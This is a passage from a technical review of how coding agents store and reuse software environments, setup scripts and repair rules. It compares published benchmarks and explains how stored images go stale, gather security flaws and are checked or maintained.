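| Claude Code | 71.5% | 50.3% | 1.85 million | 36.5 |
| SetupX | 52.5% | 45.9% | 0.91 million | 85.0 |
| SWE-agent | 50.0% | 35.6% | 1.89 million | 71.7 |
| Repo2Run | 42.5% | 34.7% | 1.13 million | 37.5 |

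SetupX did better than the other specialised setup agents in the comparison, but Claude Code, which had no library, built working environments far more often. SetupX used the fewest tokens and took the most steps. It averaged about 11,000 tokens per step, compared with 51,000 for Claude Code, so it probably sends the model much less text each time. That would save tokens whether or not the records help.

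The scoring may partly explain the low success rate. SetupX changes a live container instead of writing a Dockerfile, so Pan and colleagues replayed its surviving commands on a fresh copy of the repository. Only 126 of the 200 replays produced an image. Some of the other 74 environments may have worked in their original containers.

Pan and colleagues did not run SetupX without its library of records, so their comparison cannot show what the records contributed. The evidence for that still comes from the SetupX paper, which tested the system with and without its records.

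### Trying known solutions first

An agent can save more by calling the model only after stored solutions have failed. *Escaping Python Dependency Hell* (Poweska, Oyanguren and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 2,891 short Python programs with broken dependencies. Its system, PLLM+, first reads a program's syntax to find the oldest Python version that could run it. It then looks up package lists that worked for that program before, and builds and runs the program with each one, starting with the shortest. If they all fail, it consults the current package index and lets a language model propose repairs.

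The baseline was PLLM, a method from *The Last Dependency Crusade* (2025) in which a model suggests packages, reads the error and tries again. PLLM fixed 1,169 programs in an average of 368.7 seconds each. PLLM+ fixed 1,500, with an average of 71.8 seconds and a median of 21.5.

Replaying stored package lists accounted for 1,495 of the 1,500 fixes. But those lists came from earlier attempts by PLLM and two other tools on the same 2,891 programs, so the experiment measures how well a library works when exactly the same job is repeated. The average of 71.8 seconds also excludes the time those tools spent finding the solutions.

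The model, Gemma 2, fixed only 5 of the 1,396 programs that replay had left unsolved. The unsolved programs were probably the hardest cases, and Gemma 2 is an old model. The figures are weak evidence of how PLLM+ would perform on a program it had never seen, which Poweska and colleagues suggest testing next.

Stored fixes can also work across projects. In *RELAY*, Nourry and Higo (2026) had a model write repair rules for old software that no longer builds. Each rule specifies the failure it applies to and the change to make, and a program can apply it without calling the model again. One rule finds the name of a missing Rust toolchain in the error message and installs it. That rule restored 22 builds in seven projects. In all, 52 rules contributed to 469 restored builds.

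On 50 broken builds, the rules restored about as many as agents that worked on each case separately, but the agents needed 2.3 to 3.6 times as many build attempts per success. Nourry and Higo chose builds they had already repaired, which should favour the rules. The two methods succeeded on different builds, and using the rules first and then an agent on the builds that were still broken restored 37 to 39.

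Nourry and Higo also tested whether the rules caused the builds to succeed. They took builds that had succeeded after a repair and reran each with and without the saved changes. Of 49 usable pairs, 24 built only with the repair and 25 built either way. Attributing all 49 successes to the stored fixes would roughly double their apparent benefit. SetupX's usage counts have this weakness because they track what happened after the agent used a record, not what would have happened without it.

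### Libraries that agents barely use

Research on mathematical problem-solving gives a stronger reason for caution. TroVE writes Python functions to solve word problems and stores them for later questions. LEGO-Prover does the same with lemmas, small proved results that can serve as steps in a longer proof. Both papers reported higher accuracy and presented the libraries as reusable.

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined how often two systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, reused what they had stored. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but in the published logs of solved problems only one appeared word for word in a second solution. When the team reran TroVE on 3,201 test questions, it finished with 15 stored functions. Only two of them, which test for prime numbers and perfect squares, helped in later correct answers, three times in total.

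The researchers then stopped TroVE from using its library but gave it the same number of attempts per question. Its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested. They attribute the original gains to TroVE generating 15 answers and choosing the most common one. When LEGO-Prover could no longer share lemmas between problems, it solved only one fewer of 12 problems than before.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, took computation into account. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover proved 29.3% of a sample of problems, compared with 23.1% for a simpler method that asks the model directly for a formal proof. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. When both methods used the same amount, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8%, and the difference between the methods was within the variation between runs.

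Higher accuracy therefore does not prove that an agent reused anything. Using 10% more tokens is unlikely to explain EnvPilot's 14 extra successes out of 112. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often the agent followed a retrieved record, and the model can ignore the records in its prompt, much as it can ignore LEGO-Prover's lemmas.

### Why environments are easier to reuse

A saved environment is harder for an agent to ignore than a saved function, because once the agent starts a container from an image, every program it runs depends on the stored files. A capable model can also write a small function, such as a test for prime numbers, in seconds, but a large package takes just as long to download and compile however well the model understands it.

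Setup problems also recur. Of 4,513 failed builds that Nourry and Higo examined, 71% belonged to groups of five or more with the same initial failure. The same projects also come up again each time a developer reports a bug or proposes a change. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions in TroVE's test, by contrast, were too varied for a library to help much, and that Python's standard packages already covered what the questions had in common.

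*MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reusing whole environments helps in this situation. The system looks for a stored environment from the same version of the project. If there is none, it takes the closest newer one, on the theory that newer environments usually support older code. It runs the new task's tests there, and if they fail, an agent adds commands to adapt the environment. If that fails, the system builds a new environment from scratch.

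They tested it on Python projects with ten tasks each, using the Kimi-K2 model.

| Version of the system | Tasks completed through reuse | All tasks passed | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuse with adaptation | 39.0% | 59.0% | 2,314 s |
| Reuse without adaptation | 25.0% | 52.0% | 2,777 s |
| No reuse | 0% | 40.5% | 4,283 s |

Reuse with adaptation cut the average time by 46%, even counting the tasks on which reuse failed and the system had to start again. It also raised the success rate, because an agent that starts from a working environment avoids many of the decisions that can go wrong in a new installation. Guo and colleagues also counted the tasks that passed in a stored environment, so accuracy is not the only evidence of reuse.

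The benefit depended on how many tasks came from the same repository. With one task per repository, the system reused almost nothing and performed about as well as one that always built from scratch. The reuse rate rose steadily to 39% as the number of tasks per repository grew to ten. A team that returns to the same few projects every week could expect a similar gain, but an agent that rarely sees a repository twice would mostly store images it never loads.

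## How stored environments and tools go out of date

A stored environment saves work only while it still runs. An image keeps its original software, which gradually becomes outdated. A setup script downloads its software again at every build, so it can break when those downloads change.

### How each form ages

An image installs nothing when it starts, so new releases and deleted packages cannot affect the programs inside it. But those programs never receive security fixes, and any website, password or data they rely on may change while the programs stay the same. An image can also be reused only if someone keeps it available. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, looked for 3,620 images that projects had published in 2023 and found that 2,079 were no longer accessible.

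An unpinned script installs the newest suitable version of each package on the day it runs. This brings in security fixes along with any changes in how the packages behave. The build may fail, or it may succeed and produce an environment that the agent never tested.

A script that pins package versions usually lasts longer, but it fails when one of those versions is no longer available. Python's public package index keeps most old releases, but some Linux distributions remove a package's old version from their servers when they publish a new one. A script that pins a system package can therefore fail within weeks. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, as an image does.

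Repair records also go out of date. The tide project's record recommends a NumPy version below 2, but the NumPy developers never published ready-made builds of those versions for Python 3.13. On a machine with that Python version, pip would try to compile NumPy from source, which may fail.

### One tool over a year

Some of these failures stop the program with an error, while others silently produce a plausible but wrong result.

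A larger version of the tide project might download a table of harbour corrections from a university's website during setup, then use an access key to fetch readings from a port's web service when it runs. Just before pandas 3 comes out, an agent saves the project three times, as an image, as a script that pins every package, and as a script that runs "pip install pandas" without specifying a version. Later agents start the image or run one of the scripts in a new container.

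| Change during the year | Image | Pinned script | Unpinned script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas 3 comes out | No effect | No effect | Silent: the average includes faulty readings |
| The correction table moves | Silent if the values have changed | Loud | Loud |
| The web service changes its time zone | Silent: high tide at the wrong hour | Silent: the same error | Silent: the same error |
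| The access key expires | Silent if the program falls back on old readings | Loud | Loud |

The new pandas release affects a line that removes faulty readings:

```
tides["level"][tides["faulty"]] = None
```

This line changes the table in pandas 2, but in pandas 3 it changes only a temporary copy and prints a warning, so the faulty readings stay in the average. The project's tests will catch this only if their sample data include a faulty reading.

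A few months later, the university moves the correction table. The image already contains a copy, but both scripts need to download it. If they use the download program curl with its default settings, curl saves the website's error page under the table's file name and returns an exit code of 0. Setup appears to succeed, and the error comes later, when the tide program tries to read the page as a table. With the "--fail" option, curl would report the problem at once. The image avoids the error, but if the university moved the table because it had corrected some values, the image will keep using the old ones.

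The port then switches its readings from local time to UTC without renaming the time field. All three versions accept the new data and report high tide at the wrong hour. Pinning cannot prevent this, because the service runs on the port's computers. If the port had also renamed the field, the program would have stopped with an error.

At the end of the year the access key expires, and the service rejects the program's request. The program would normally stop. But if its developer made it use the last downloaded readings when the service is unavailable, it could report last year's tides, because the image may still contain readings from the agent's original test. A new container built from a script has no old readings to use.

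In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) list eight types of change that can break an agent's stored skills, including moved addresses, new package versions, altered data formats and changes in authentication. For their DriftBench test, they found 107 real changes in package registries and changelogs.

### How often old Dockerfiles still build

Malka and colleagues also tested whether Dockerfiles still build as they age. They took 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and reran them less than two years later. Only 3,836 (72%) still produced an image. A missing base image, the fault that broke OpenAgent's photo-restoration Dockerfile, caused just 43 of the 1,462 failures.

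The true rate of usable environments was probably lower, because Malka and colleagues counted a build as successful if Docker reported no error. For example, a Dockerfile for the tide project that didn't specify a NumPy version would have installed NumPy 1 in 2023 and the incompatible NumPy 2 in 2025, and both builds would have counted as successes.

Rebuilding an image usually changed its contents. Malka and colleagues could compare the packages in the rebuilt and original images in 1,096 cases. In only 70 of these did every package version match the original. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages differed in version.

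Most of the changes were small. When the researchers compared only the first two parts of each version number, so that 2.0.3 and 2.0.4 counted as the same, half of the images differed in fewer than 3% of their packages. Small releases mostly fix bugs, so many of the rebuilt images may have been at least as good as the old ones. But 523 of them had gained or lost at least one package.

Malka and colleagues then checked whether Dockerfiles that followed common advice, including advice to pin versions, had lasted better. Following it made a statistically significant difference but explained little of the variation. Following some pinning rules was associated with slightly poorer matches to the original image. Docker's official images did better than the rest, with 106 of 121 Dockerfiles (88%) still building, possibly because experts maintain them.

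One possible reason for the weak effect of pinning is that a Dockerfile can pin the packages it names but not their dependencies. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) gives an example of a reproducible Dockerfile that pins its base image and version 3.0.0 of Flask, a package for building websites. Two builds produced identical images. But installing Flask also installs several packages that the Dockerfile does not pin, so a build a year later could contain newer versions of them.

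Solarin tested 2,000 GitHub repositories whose owners had modified a Dockerfile in 2024, and only 56.1% produced an image. *DockerMock* (2021) found a similar failure rate, with 120 of 294 recently active projects (41%) failing to build. Malka and colleagues' 72% is a better guide for an experience library because they started with builds that had once worked, as a library should. The other two studies included Dockerfiles that may never have worked, and Solarin's failures also included timeouts and repositories that could not be copied.

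Of the 1,123 repositories that built successfully, only 30 produced exactly the same image twice. Many of the differences were in timestamps, logs and file order, so the result is weak evidence about ageing. But because rebuilt images rarely match exactly, an agent can't rely on matching hashes to confirm a rebuild.

People probably wrote nearly all the Dockerfiles from 2023. Scripts written by agents may work for a longer or shorter time, depending on how carefully the agents pin versions.

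### Known flaws in unchanged images

An image can become less secure even if none of its files change. A security scanner lists the packages in the image and looks them up in a database of known flaws. *ORCA* (2025), a study of container scanning, notes that this lookup must be repeated because researchers discover new flaws every day. Scans of the same image may find no flaws in January and several critical ones in June.

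*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) scanned 52,895 of the images that people download most from Docker's public registry, either directly or as part of other images. Of these, 96.3% had at least one known flaw and 93.4% had at least one critical flaw. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings, compared with 1,085 for those last updated earlier.

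These counts exaggerate the number of separate flaws because Kapelinski and colleagues used three vulnerability scanners and counted a flaw once for each scanner that reported it. Two-thirds of the distinct flaws appeared in only one scanner's results, and none of the scanners tested whether an attacker could use a flaw. The comparison by age is between different images, so it does not show how quickly flaws build up in any one of them. Projects that update often may also choose safer packages.

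People stick to an outdated image that "just works" because upgrading always involves some risk, according to *On The Relation Between Outdated Docker Containers, Severity Vulnerabilities and Bugs* (2018). *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) cites a study of more than two million images in which software makers took an average of 181 days to fix a flaw, and the developers of the images took another 422 days to include the fix. Those figures are old, but fixes could take even longer to reach an agent's private library if nobody is responsible for rebuilding its images.

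### The PHP fixes of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on many web servers. On 21 October 2026, its developers released versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35 to fix two critical flaws. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws could let an attacker without an account run code on a server. The Foundation urges everyone who runs PHP to update immediately.

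If an agent had saved an image of a PHP website on 20 October, the image would have contained the flaws. It would still contain them today unless someone had rebuilt it. The website would work normally and its tests would pass, so this is a silent failure. Updating PHP on the host machine would not help, because each image has its own copy of PHP (Kubisz, 2026, *PHP2Shell and Docker*). Updating the website's code would not help either, since the flaws are in PHP itself.

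Attackers exploit these flaws through web requests, so there is much less risk if the agent runs the image in a container that nobody else can reach than if it uses the image to host a public website. Kubisz reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw such attacks on the day of the release.

Even a rebuild does not always bring in the fix. A Dockerfile that pins PHP 8.4.21 will install the same flawed version again, and Docker may reuse a stored layer from an earlier build. For PHP 8.1 and older, the PHP project published no fixed release, only source code patches for people who compile PHP themselves. Kubisz found that the most popular image of Cacti, a network-monitoring program, used PHP 7.2 and had last been updated in May 2021.

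LinuxServer.io, which publishes images of many web applications, announced in *PHP CVE-2026-109618/109619* (2026) that it had updated all its supported images by 22 October but would not add the fixes to older versions. An agent that had pinned an older version would download the same vulnerable software each time.

A'râbi (2026), in *How to Fix PHP2Shell (CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619)*, recommends getting the fixed PHP image, rebuilding the application on it, replacing the running container and then verifying the result. A'râbi also advises naming the exact version, such as 8.4.27, to ensure that the build includes the October fix.

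That version was soon out of date as well. On 19 November, the PHP developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). An agent that had followed the advice in October and saved its new Dockerfile would have kept installing the incomplete fix until someone changed the version number.

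### Damage from the agent's own edits

An agent can also spoil a stored item even if nothing outside it has changed. Many systems let agents revise their notes after each task, and a revision that suits the latest task may make the notes less useful for earlier tasks.

*SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a system where a strong model writes rules for a weaker one. When the weak model fails a task, the strong model compares its own attempt with the failed one and proposes a change to the rules. The system keeps the change only if the weak model then succeeds at that task. Before proposing a change, the strong model can look up why it made earlier edits and which attempts prompted them. Shi and colleagues also ran the system without this history and found three kinds of damage.

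The first was a rule for copying numbers from scanned documents, which kept changing to fit the latest case. One edit told the model to keep units, as in "10 mg". A later edit told it to leave out units that the question had already given, and another changed the rule again for currencies. Each edit was reasonable for its own case. When the strong model had the history, it instead wrote two stable rules, one about units in the question and one about currency symbols in the document.

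Without the history, the list of rules for spreadsheet tasks grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words. It included repairs for particular cells, such as P6:Q6, that would seldom matter in another spreadsheet. With the history, the strong model merged similar cases and ended with 6 rules and 522 words.

An edit could also overwrite useful knowledge. One spreadsheet rule explained how to calculate a bonus that depended on income bands. After a failure on a different kind of sum, the strong model turned the rule into a general instruction to write working code. The change solved the new task but weakened the model's performance on bonus calculations.

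| Version of the system | Spreadsheet tasks | Maths questions | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 9.3% | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Rules edited without the history | 14.6% | 27.4% | 58.7% |
| Rules edited with the history | 24.3% | 54.8% | 66.8% |

Even the damaged rules were better than none. There were five maths rules without the history and four with it, yet the scores were far apart. Bloat therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and the rules' content must have mattered more than their number. Each score comes from a single run, but the maths gap of 34 out of 124 questions is probably too large to be chance.

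Other evidence suggests that agents are poor judges of what to store. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark called SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Skills the agents generated themselves lowered the rates by 1.3 points.

Setup tools edit their stored text in similar ways, though Shi and colleagues did not test them. OpenAgent rewrites a repository's notes after each run, and SetupX merges the advice from similar repair records. If reinstalling NumPy fixed a damaged installation in another project, an agent might then replace "install a NumPy version below 2" in the tide project's record with "reinstall NumPy". The new advice would pass a test on the other project, but following it on the tide project could install NumPy 2 and bring back the original error.

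## Checking a stored item before it is used

An agent can test a saved environment before each use, but a full set of tests takes time and could still miss a change such as the port's new time zone. Companies that run coding agents in the cloud mostly rely on two quicker rules, discarding a saved environment after a fixed time and rebuilding it early if someone edits its setup.

### Time limits

Codex Cloud runs OpenAI's coding agent on OpenAI's own computers. It keeps a container for up to 12 hours after setup, according to Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Environments*, a guide that draws on OpenAI's documentation. *OpenAI Codex / Agents SDK*, a manual from the storage company MinIO, gives the same limit. A project's owner can add a maintenance script, which runs each time Codex resumes a cached container and usually reinstalls dependencies in case the project's lockfile has changed. Without that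 script, Codex only switches to the requested branch of the code.

Claude Code's cloud service keeps environments for longer. It saves the file system after the setup script finishes and starts new sessions from that copy for roughly seven days, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. Codegen, another coding-agent service, has a default limit of 24 hours. Ona, a cloud development service, has a limit of 30 days for images, according to its *Dev container image cache*. OpenAI acquired Ona in June 2026. In *OpenAI Acquires Ona (Formerly Gitpod)*, Vaughan (2026) connects the purchase with Codex tasks that now last hours or days.

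| Service | Time limit | What causes an earlier rebuild | What can run at each start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex Cloud | Up to 12 hours | A change to the setup script, maintenance script, environment variables or secrets | The maintenance script |
| Codegen | 24 hours, unless the owner sets another limit | The owner discards the snapshot | Not documented |
| Claude Code | About 7 days | A change to the setup script or the list of allowed network hosts | Commands called SessionStart hooks |
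| Ona | 30 days | A change to the configuration files or to an image they name directly, or manual deletion | Commands called lifecycle hooks |

If an environment is in constant use and outside changes come at random times, a security fix takes on average half the limit to reach it, which is 6 hours on Codex Cloud and 15 days on Ona. An image that Ona built on 20 October from a Dockerfile beginning "FROM php:8.4" would have kept the flawed version of PHP until 19 November, unless someone forced a rebuild.

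Shorter cache limits mean more time spent on setup. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer says a project's setup often takes 13 minutes or longer, and complains that tasks needing only a few changed lines take 15 minutes even with the cache. A seven-day limit would mean fewer rebuilds, but this project's current setup would be too long for Claude Code's cache, because Anthropic tells users to keep setup scripts under about five minutes.

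A time limit also keeps an environment that broke an hour after the agent saved it, and it discards environments that still work. If the rebuild then fails because a package has disappeared, the agent has lost a working environment for nothing. A library can avoid this by keeping the old image until the new one passes its checks.

A cache can preserve a failed installation. Claude Code will not start a session if the setup script returns an error, so Anthropic suggests adding "|| true" to non-critical commands, which hides their failures. If one of these commands fails to download a package while the service is preparing the snapshot, later sessions will lack that package until the snapshot expires or someone changes the setup.

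Commands that run at each start pick up changes in the project more reliably than changes outside it, such as new package releases. "pip install pandas" does nothing if a suitable version of pandas is already present, so a maintenance script or SessionStart hook containing that line would leave pandas 2 in place after pandas 3 came out. If a developer pinned a new version in the requirements file, "pip install -r requirements.txt" would install it.

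### When the key stays the same

A service computes a cache key from an environment's setup so that it can reuse the environment when the same setup comes up again. Ona's key is a hash of the main configuration file, "devcontainer.json", and any Dockerfile it refers to. If the configuration file names an existing image directly, the key also includes that image's hash. But Ona does not monitor a base image named in the Dockerfile's "FROM" line.

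Suppose the tide project's Dockerfile has two lines:

```
FROM python:3.12
RUN pip install pandas
```

The table follows the project for a month, with an invented hash.

| Day | What happens | Hash | pandas version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ona builds and caches the image | 7c1e | 2.3.3 |
| 10 | pandas 3 comes out | 7c1e | 2.3.3 |
| 20 | A colleague starts the project from the cache | 7c1e | 2.3.3 |
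| 31 | The image has expired, so Ona builds a new one | 7c1e | 3.0.0 |

The hash stays the same throughout because nobody has edited the files. From day 10 to day 30, a new build would give a different result, but the hash doesn't show this. On day 31 the version changes, and the faulty readings end up in the average. A developer who searched the project's history for the cause would find no change on that date.

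Two people can also get different results on the same day. Ona shares the cache only within a project, so someone who started an environment from the same Dockerfile outside the project on day 20 would have got pandas 3. *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends lockfiles because cached and fresh containers may otherwise contain different package versions.

But the key has to include the lockfile itself. The hash inputs listed in Ona's documentation do not include files that a Dockerfile copies into the image, such as a lockfile or requirements file. A developer who changed a pinned version in one of those files might therefore still get the old image. An experience library could instead use a key that covers every file the build reads.

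A key can miss a new package release. The listed triggers for a Codex rebuild are all edits to scripts or settings, and a new release does not alter the word "latest" in a setup script. Codex would therefore keep using the old container until it expired. Vaughan advises against installing the "latest" version of a package in the script on the grounds that changes trigger a rebuild, but a new release would not trigger one.

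An agent has to look outside the project to detect the new release. The command "pip list --outdated" compares the installed packages with the public index, but it would report pandas as outdated every day in an environment deliberately kept on version 2.0.3. An agent that rebuilt after every report would gain little from its cache.

### Checking only the assumptions that matter

SkillGuard, a system by Fan and colleagues, tries to identify which changes affect a stored item. It checks skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a job and may mix prose, commands and sample settings. Setup scripts and repair records contain many of the same assumptions as skills, but the researchers did not test SkillGuard on libraries of saved environments.

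A skill for the tide project might contain these lines:

```
# Adapted from https://example.org/old-pandas-guide
pip install pandas==2.0.3 numpy==1.26.4
curl --fail -O https://example.edu/harbour/corrections.csv
```

SkillGuard first searches the text for 15 families of patterns, including web addresses, version numbers, Docker images and environment variables. Here it would find two addresses and two pinned packages. A language model then looks for assumptions that have no fixed pattern, such as the format of a reply from a web service, and writes a record for each item:

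```
c = (t, r, v, e)

t = type of assumption        v = value to check
r = role in the skill         e = the text it came from
```

Fan and colleagues call each record a contract. Each one covers a single assumption, whereas BootstrapAgent's contract covers a whole setup. Most skills produced between 15 and 40 records.

The role is either operational or incidental. The address of the correction table is operational because the program needs the file, while the address of the old guide is incidental because the program works without it. SkillGuard drops the incidental records before it checks anything. If the university and the guide's publisher both moved their pages, it should report only the missing table, whereas a monitor that tested every address would report both.

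SkillGuard can check the remaining records against a list of known changes, each with an old and a new value. It reports a violation if an operational record has a compatible type and its value matches the old one in full or in part, or shares enough meaningful words with it. Without such a list, SkillGuard consults live sources such as package registries and the responses from web addresses. The model has to read a skill only when the skill enters the library or changes, and comparing its records with the list needs no further model calls.

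### Results on DriftBench

Fan and colleagues built DriftBench from 49 skills in seven areas of programming. It contains 880 pairs, each matching a skill with a change. Of these, 174 use changes that a language model proposed, 107 use real changes, and 599 are controls in which the skill should remain valid. Among the controls, 49 leave everything the same, 300 only reformat the document, and the hardest 250 change a value that the skill does not depend on, such as a version number in a comment.

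SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, so its true false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 0.6%. Automated probes that tested values without first sorting them had a false-alarm rate of 40%. The real difference may be smaller, because the probes were probably tested on a different set of cases. Their published precision (60%), recall (30%) and false-alarm rate are consistent only if that set had about twice as many harmful changes as controls, while DriftBench has about twice as many controls as harmful changes.

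With Qwen3.6-Plus, the best of five models, SkillGuard found 32 of 42 harmful changes, a recall of 76%. The table gives the results for each of DriftBench's eight types of change, with an invented example of each from the tide project.

| Type of change | Example | Detected | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| URL change | The correction table moves | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Version bump | A new version of pandas replaces the pinned one | 4 of 4 | 4 |
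| API migration | The port replaces its web service with a new one | 5 of 6 | 5 |
| Dependency update | pandas starts to require a newer NumPy | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| Configuration change | A setting gets a new name | 6 of 9 | 5 |
| Deprecation | pandas withdraws a function the program uses | 4 of 6 | 3 |
| Authentication change | The port replaces access keys with a login | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Schema change | The port renames the time field | 3 of 5 | 2 |

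The numbers are too small to rank the types reliably, but they fit how the system works. A web address or version number is easy to find in a document and compare, while an assumption about a data format may appear only in a sentence or an example of the output.

Recall depended heavily on the model. It fell to 62% with DeepSeek-R1 and 24% with the weakest model, although none of the five models raised a false alarm. Qwen3.6-Plus, which had the highest recall, had also proposed the artificial changes in DriftBench, and DeepSeek-R1, which came second, had helped to validate them. Other models might find the test harder because they did not help to make it.

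### What a clean result leaves undetected

A recall of 76% means that about one harmful change in four goes unreported. Some are missed because SkillGuard fails to recognise operational mentions. Two people labelled 200 mentions by hand, and SkillGuard recognised only 83% of those they considered operational, so it would have dismissed about one in six without checking them.

Other assumptions never appear in the text. If the tide skill's text omits that the port's readings are in local time, SkillGuard cannot extract that assumption and misses the switch to UTC. Even if the text included it, no package registry would list the change, and the web address would still respond normally.

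Fan and colleagues also ran SkillGuard on the 49 skills without telling it what had changed. They had labelled 22 of the skills in advance as containing at least one outdated assumption and the other 27 as containing none. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly (86% precision), and missed the other 10 outdated skills.

Of the 35 skills that SkillGuard did not flag, 10 (29%) were out of date, compared with 22 of all 49 skills (45%) before the check. Skills that pass the check are therefore safer to use, but they may still be out of date.

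An outdated skill can still work. The researchers later decided that the two apparent false alarms were correct, though they kept 86% as their main result. One was triggered by a documentation page that had moved and now redirected to its new address, which would probably not have stopped an agent. This suggests that some of the 22 outdated skills would still have worked.

### From a warning to a repair

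SkillGuard gives a model the skill, the failed record, the text that record came from and, where possible, the old and new values. The model writes two repaired versions, and SkillGuard accepts the first that passes its check. The table compares this method with other ways of prompting a repair.

| What the model received | Successful repairs | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the information that the skill was stale | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 |
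| A plain description of the change | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 |
| The failed record from SkillGuard | 25 of 32 (78%) | 1 |
| Repeated feedback on its own attempts | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 |

The model clearly does better when it is told what has changed. The evidence that SkillGuard's record works better than a plain description is weaker, because the difference between 60% and 78% could be due to chance in samples this small. The record does use fewer tokens than repeated feedback, about 10,000 per skill instead of 18,000.

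A simple replacement counts as a successful repair if the new value appears in the document and the old one is gone. This check doesn't run the program, so if a model replaced "pandas==2.0.3" with "pandas==3.0.0" in the tide skill, the edit would pass and the faulty readings would stay in the average. Replaying a setup script from a clean state and running the project's tests would provide stronger evidence.

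In a separate simulation of live monitoring, SkillGuard detected 8 of 11 outdated skills without a false alarm but repaired only 3 of them. Skills are particularly difficult to repair after a change in authentication, because the program may need a new login procedure and not just a new value.

### Maintaining a whole library

SkillGuard examines skills one at a time, so it would not notice that a library held three copies of the same advice. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, treat this as a maintenance problem for the library as a whole. Their system, SkillOps, scores every skill on five points:

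- how often recent tasks used it successfully
- how many duplicates it has
- whether its output suits the skills that depend on it
- how often it fails
- whether it has a test of its own

The library's health is the equally weighted average of these scores. When health has changed enough, SkillOps applies fixed rules. It merges duplicates, repairs skills that often fail, adds missing tests, and inserts small converters where one skill's output does not fit the next skill's input. It removes a little-used skill only if the library has a duplicate.

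SkillOps takes less than a second to make a pass over 2,000 skills and needs almost no model calls. The tradeoff is that it finds duplicates by comparing hashes of their contents, so it would probably keep "install NumPy below 2" and "install NumPy 1.26.4" as separate skills. SetupX compares meanings and might group them together.

Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on ALFWorld, a collection of simulated household tasks. They counted a task as successful if the agent's planned actions exactly matched a reference sequence. With GPT-4o-mini and a library of 200 skills, SkillOps's own agent succeeded on 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 71.9% without library maintenance.

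Seven other agents gained much less from a maintained library, between 0 and 2.9 percentage points. The largest of these gains was for an agent that chose skills by a mix of wording and meaning. Each agent made 555 attempts, so 2.9 points is about 16 extra successes, and some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

The gain also may not have come from removing bad skills. The researchers made libraries larger than 229 skills by adding deliberately damaged copies, so most of the skills in a 1,000-skill library were damaged. Maintenance should have had more to clean up there, but it improved the SkillOps agent's result by 7.6 points at both sizes.

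SkillOps's main limitation for saved environments is that it uses only the library's own contents and logs. If a package disappeared from its registry, a setup script that needed it would keep its good score until an agent tried the script and failed. SkillGuard's live checks could detect the missing package before an agent ran the script, so the two methods would complement each other.

### Whether a model notices on its own

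Some of these checks might be unnecessary if a capable model could recognise from the conversation that a stored item was out of date. The benchmark in *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar ability, but with facts about people. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an old fact and a later event that implies the fact is no longer true. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The two remarks appear in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens.

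Three questions follow each scenario. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another is worded as if it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The last is an ordinary request, such as planning this week's commute, in which the model has to apply the new information without a reminder.

Half of the scenarios change the same fact, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the standard models, 55.2%, with these results:

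| Question | The same fact changed | A related fact changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes it does | 30% | 14% |
| An ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. A model that answered a direct question correctly often still accepted the old fact when the user assumed it was true.

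Applying this to stored tools is an inference. As in the bike example, a user who asks an agent to "run the tide image on today's readings" is making an assumption, in this case that the image still works. The agent might therefore load the image even if an earlier log showed that the port had switched to UTC. But an agent can run a program and read its error messages, which gives it evidence of a kind that a chat assistant doesn't have about a user's leg.

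Every STALE scenario includes the new information somewhere in the conversation. News about tools, such as a pandas release or a withdrawn package, usually does not appear there, so even a model with a perfect STALE score would miss it unless it looked. The calendar and email tests by Xu and colleagues give more direct evidence about tools. In those tests, agents with earlier experience seldom looked up the current instructions.

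A system may retrieve new information but fail to use it. In tests by Chao and colleagues, the memory system LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered more than half of those wrongly. When the new evidence first arrived, LightMem often found the related old entry but classified only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in its memory.

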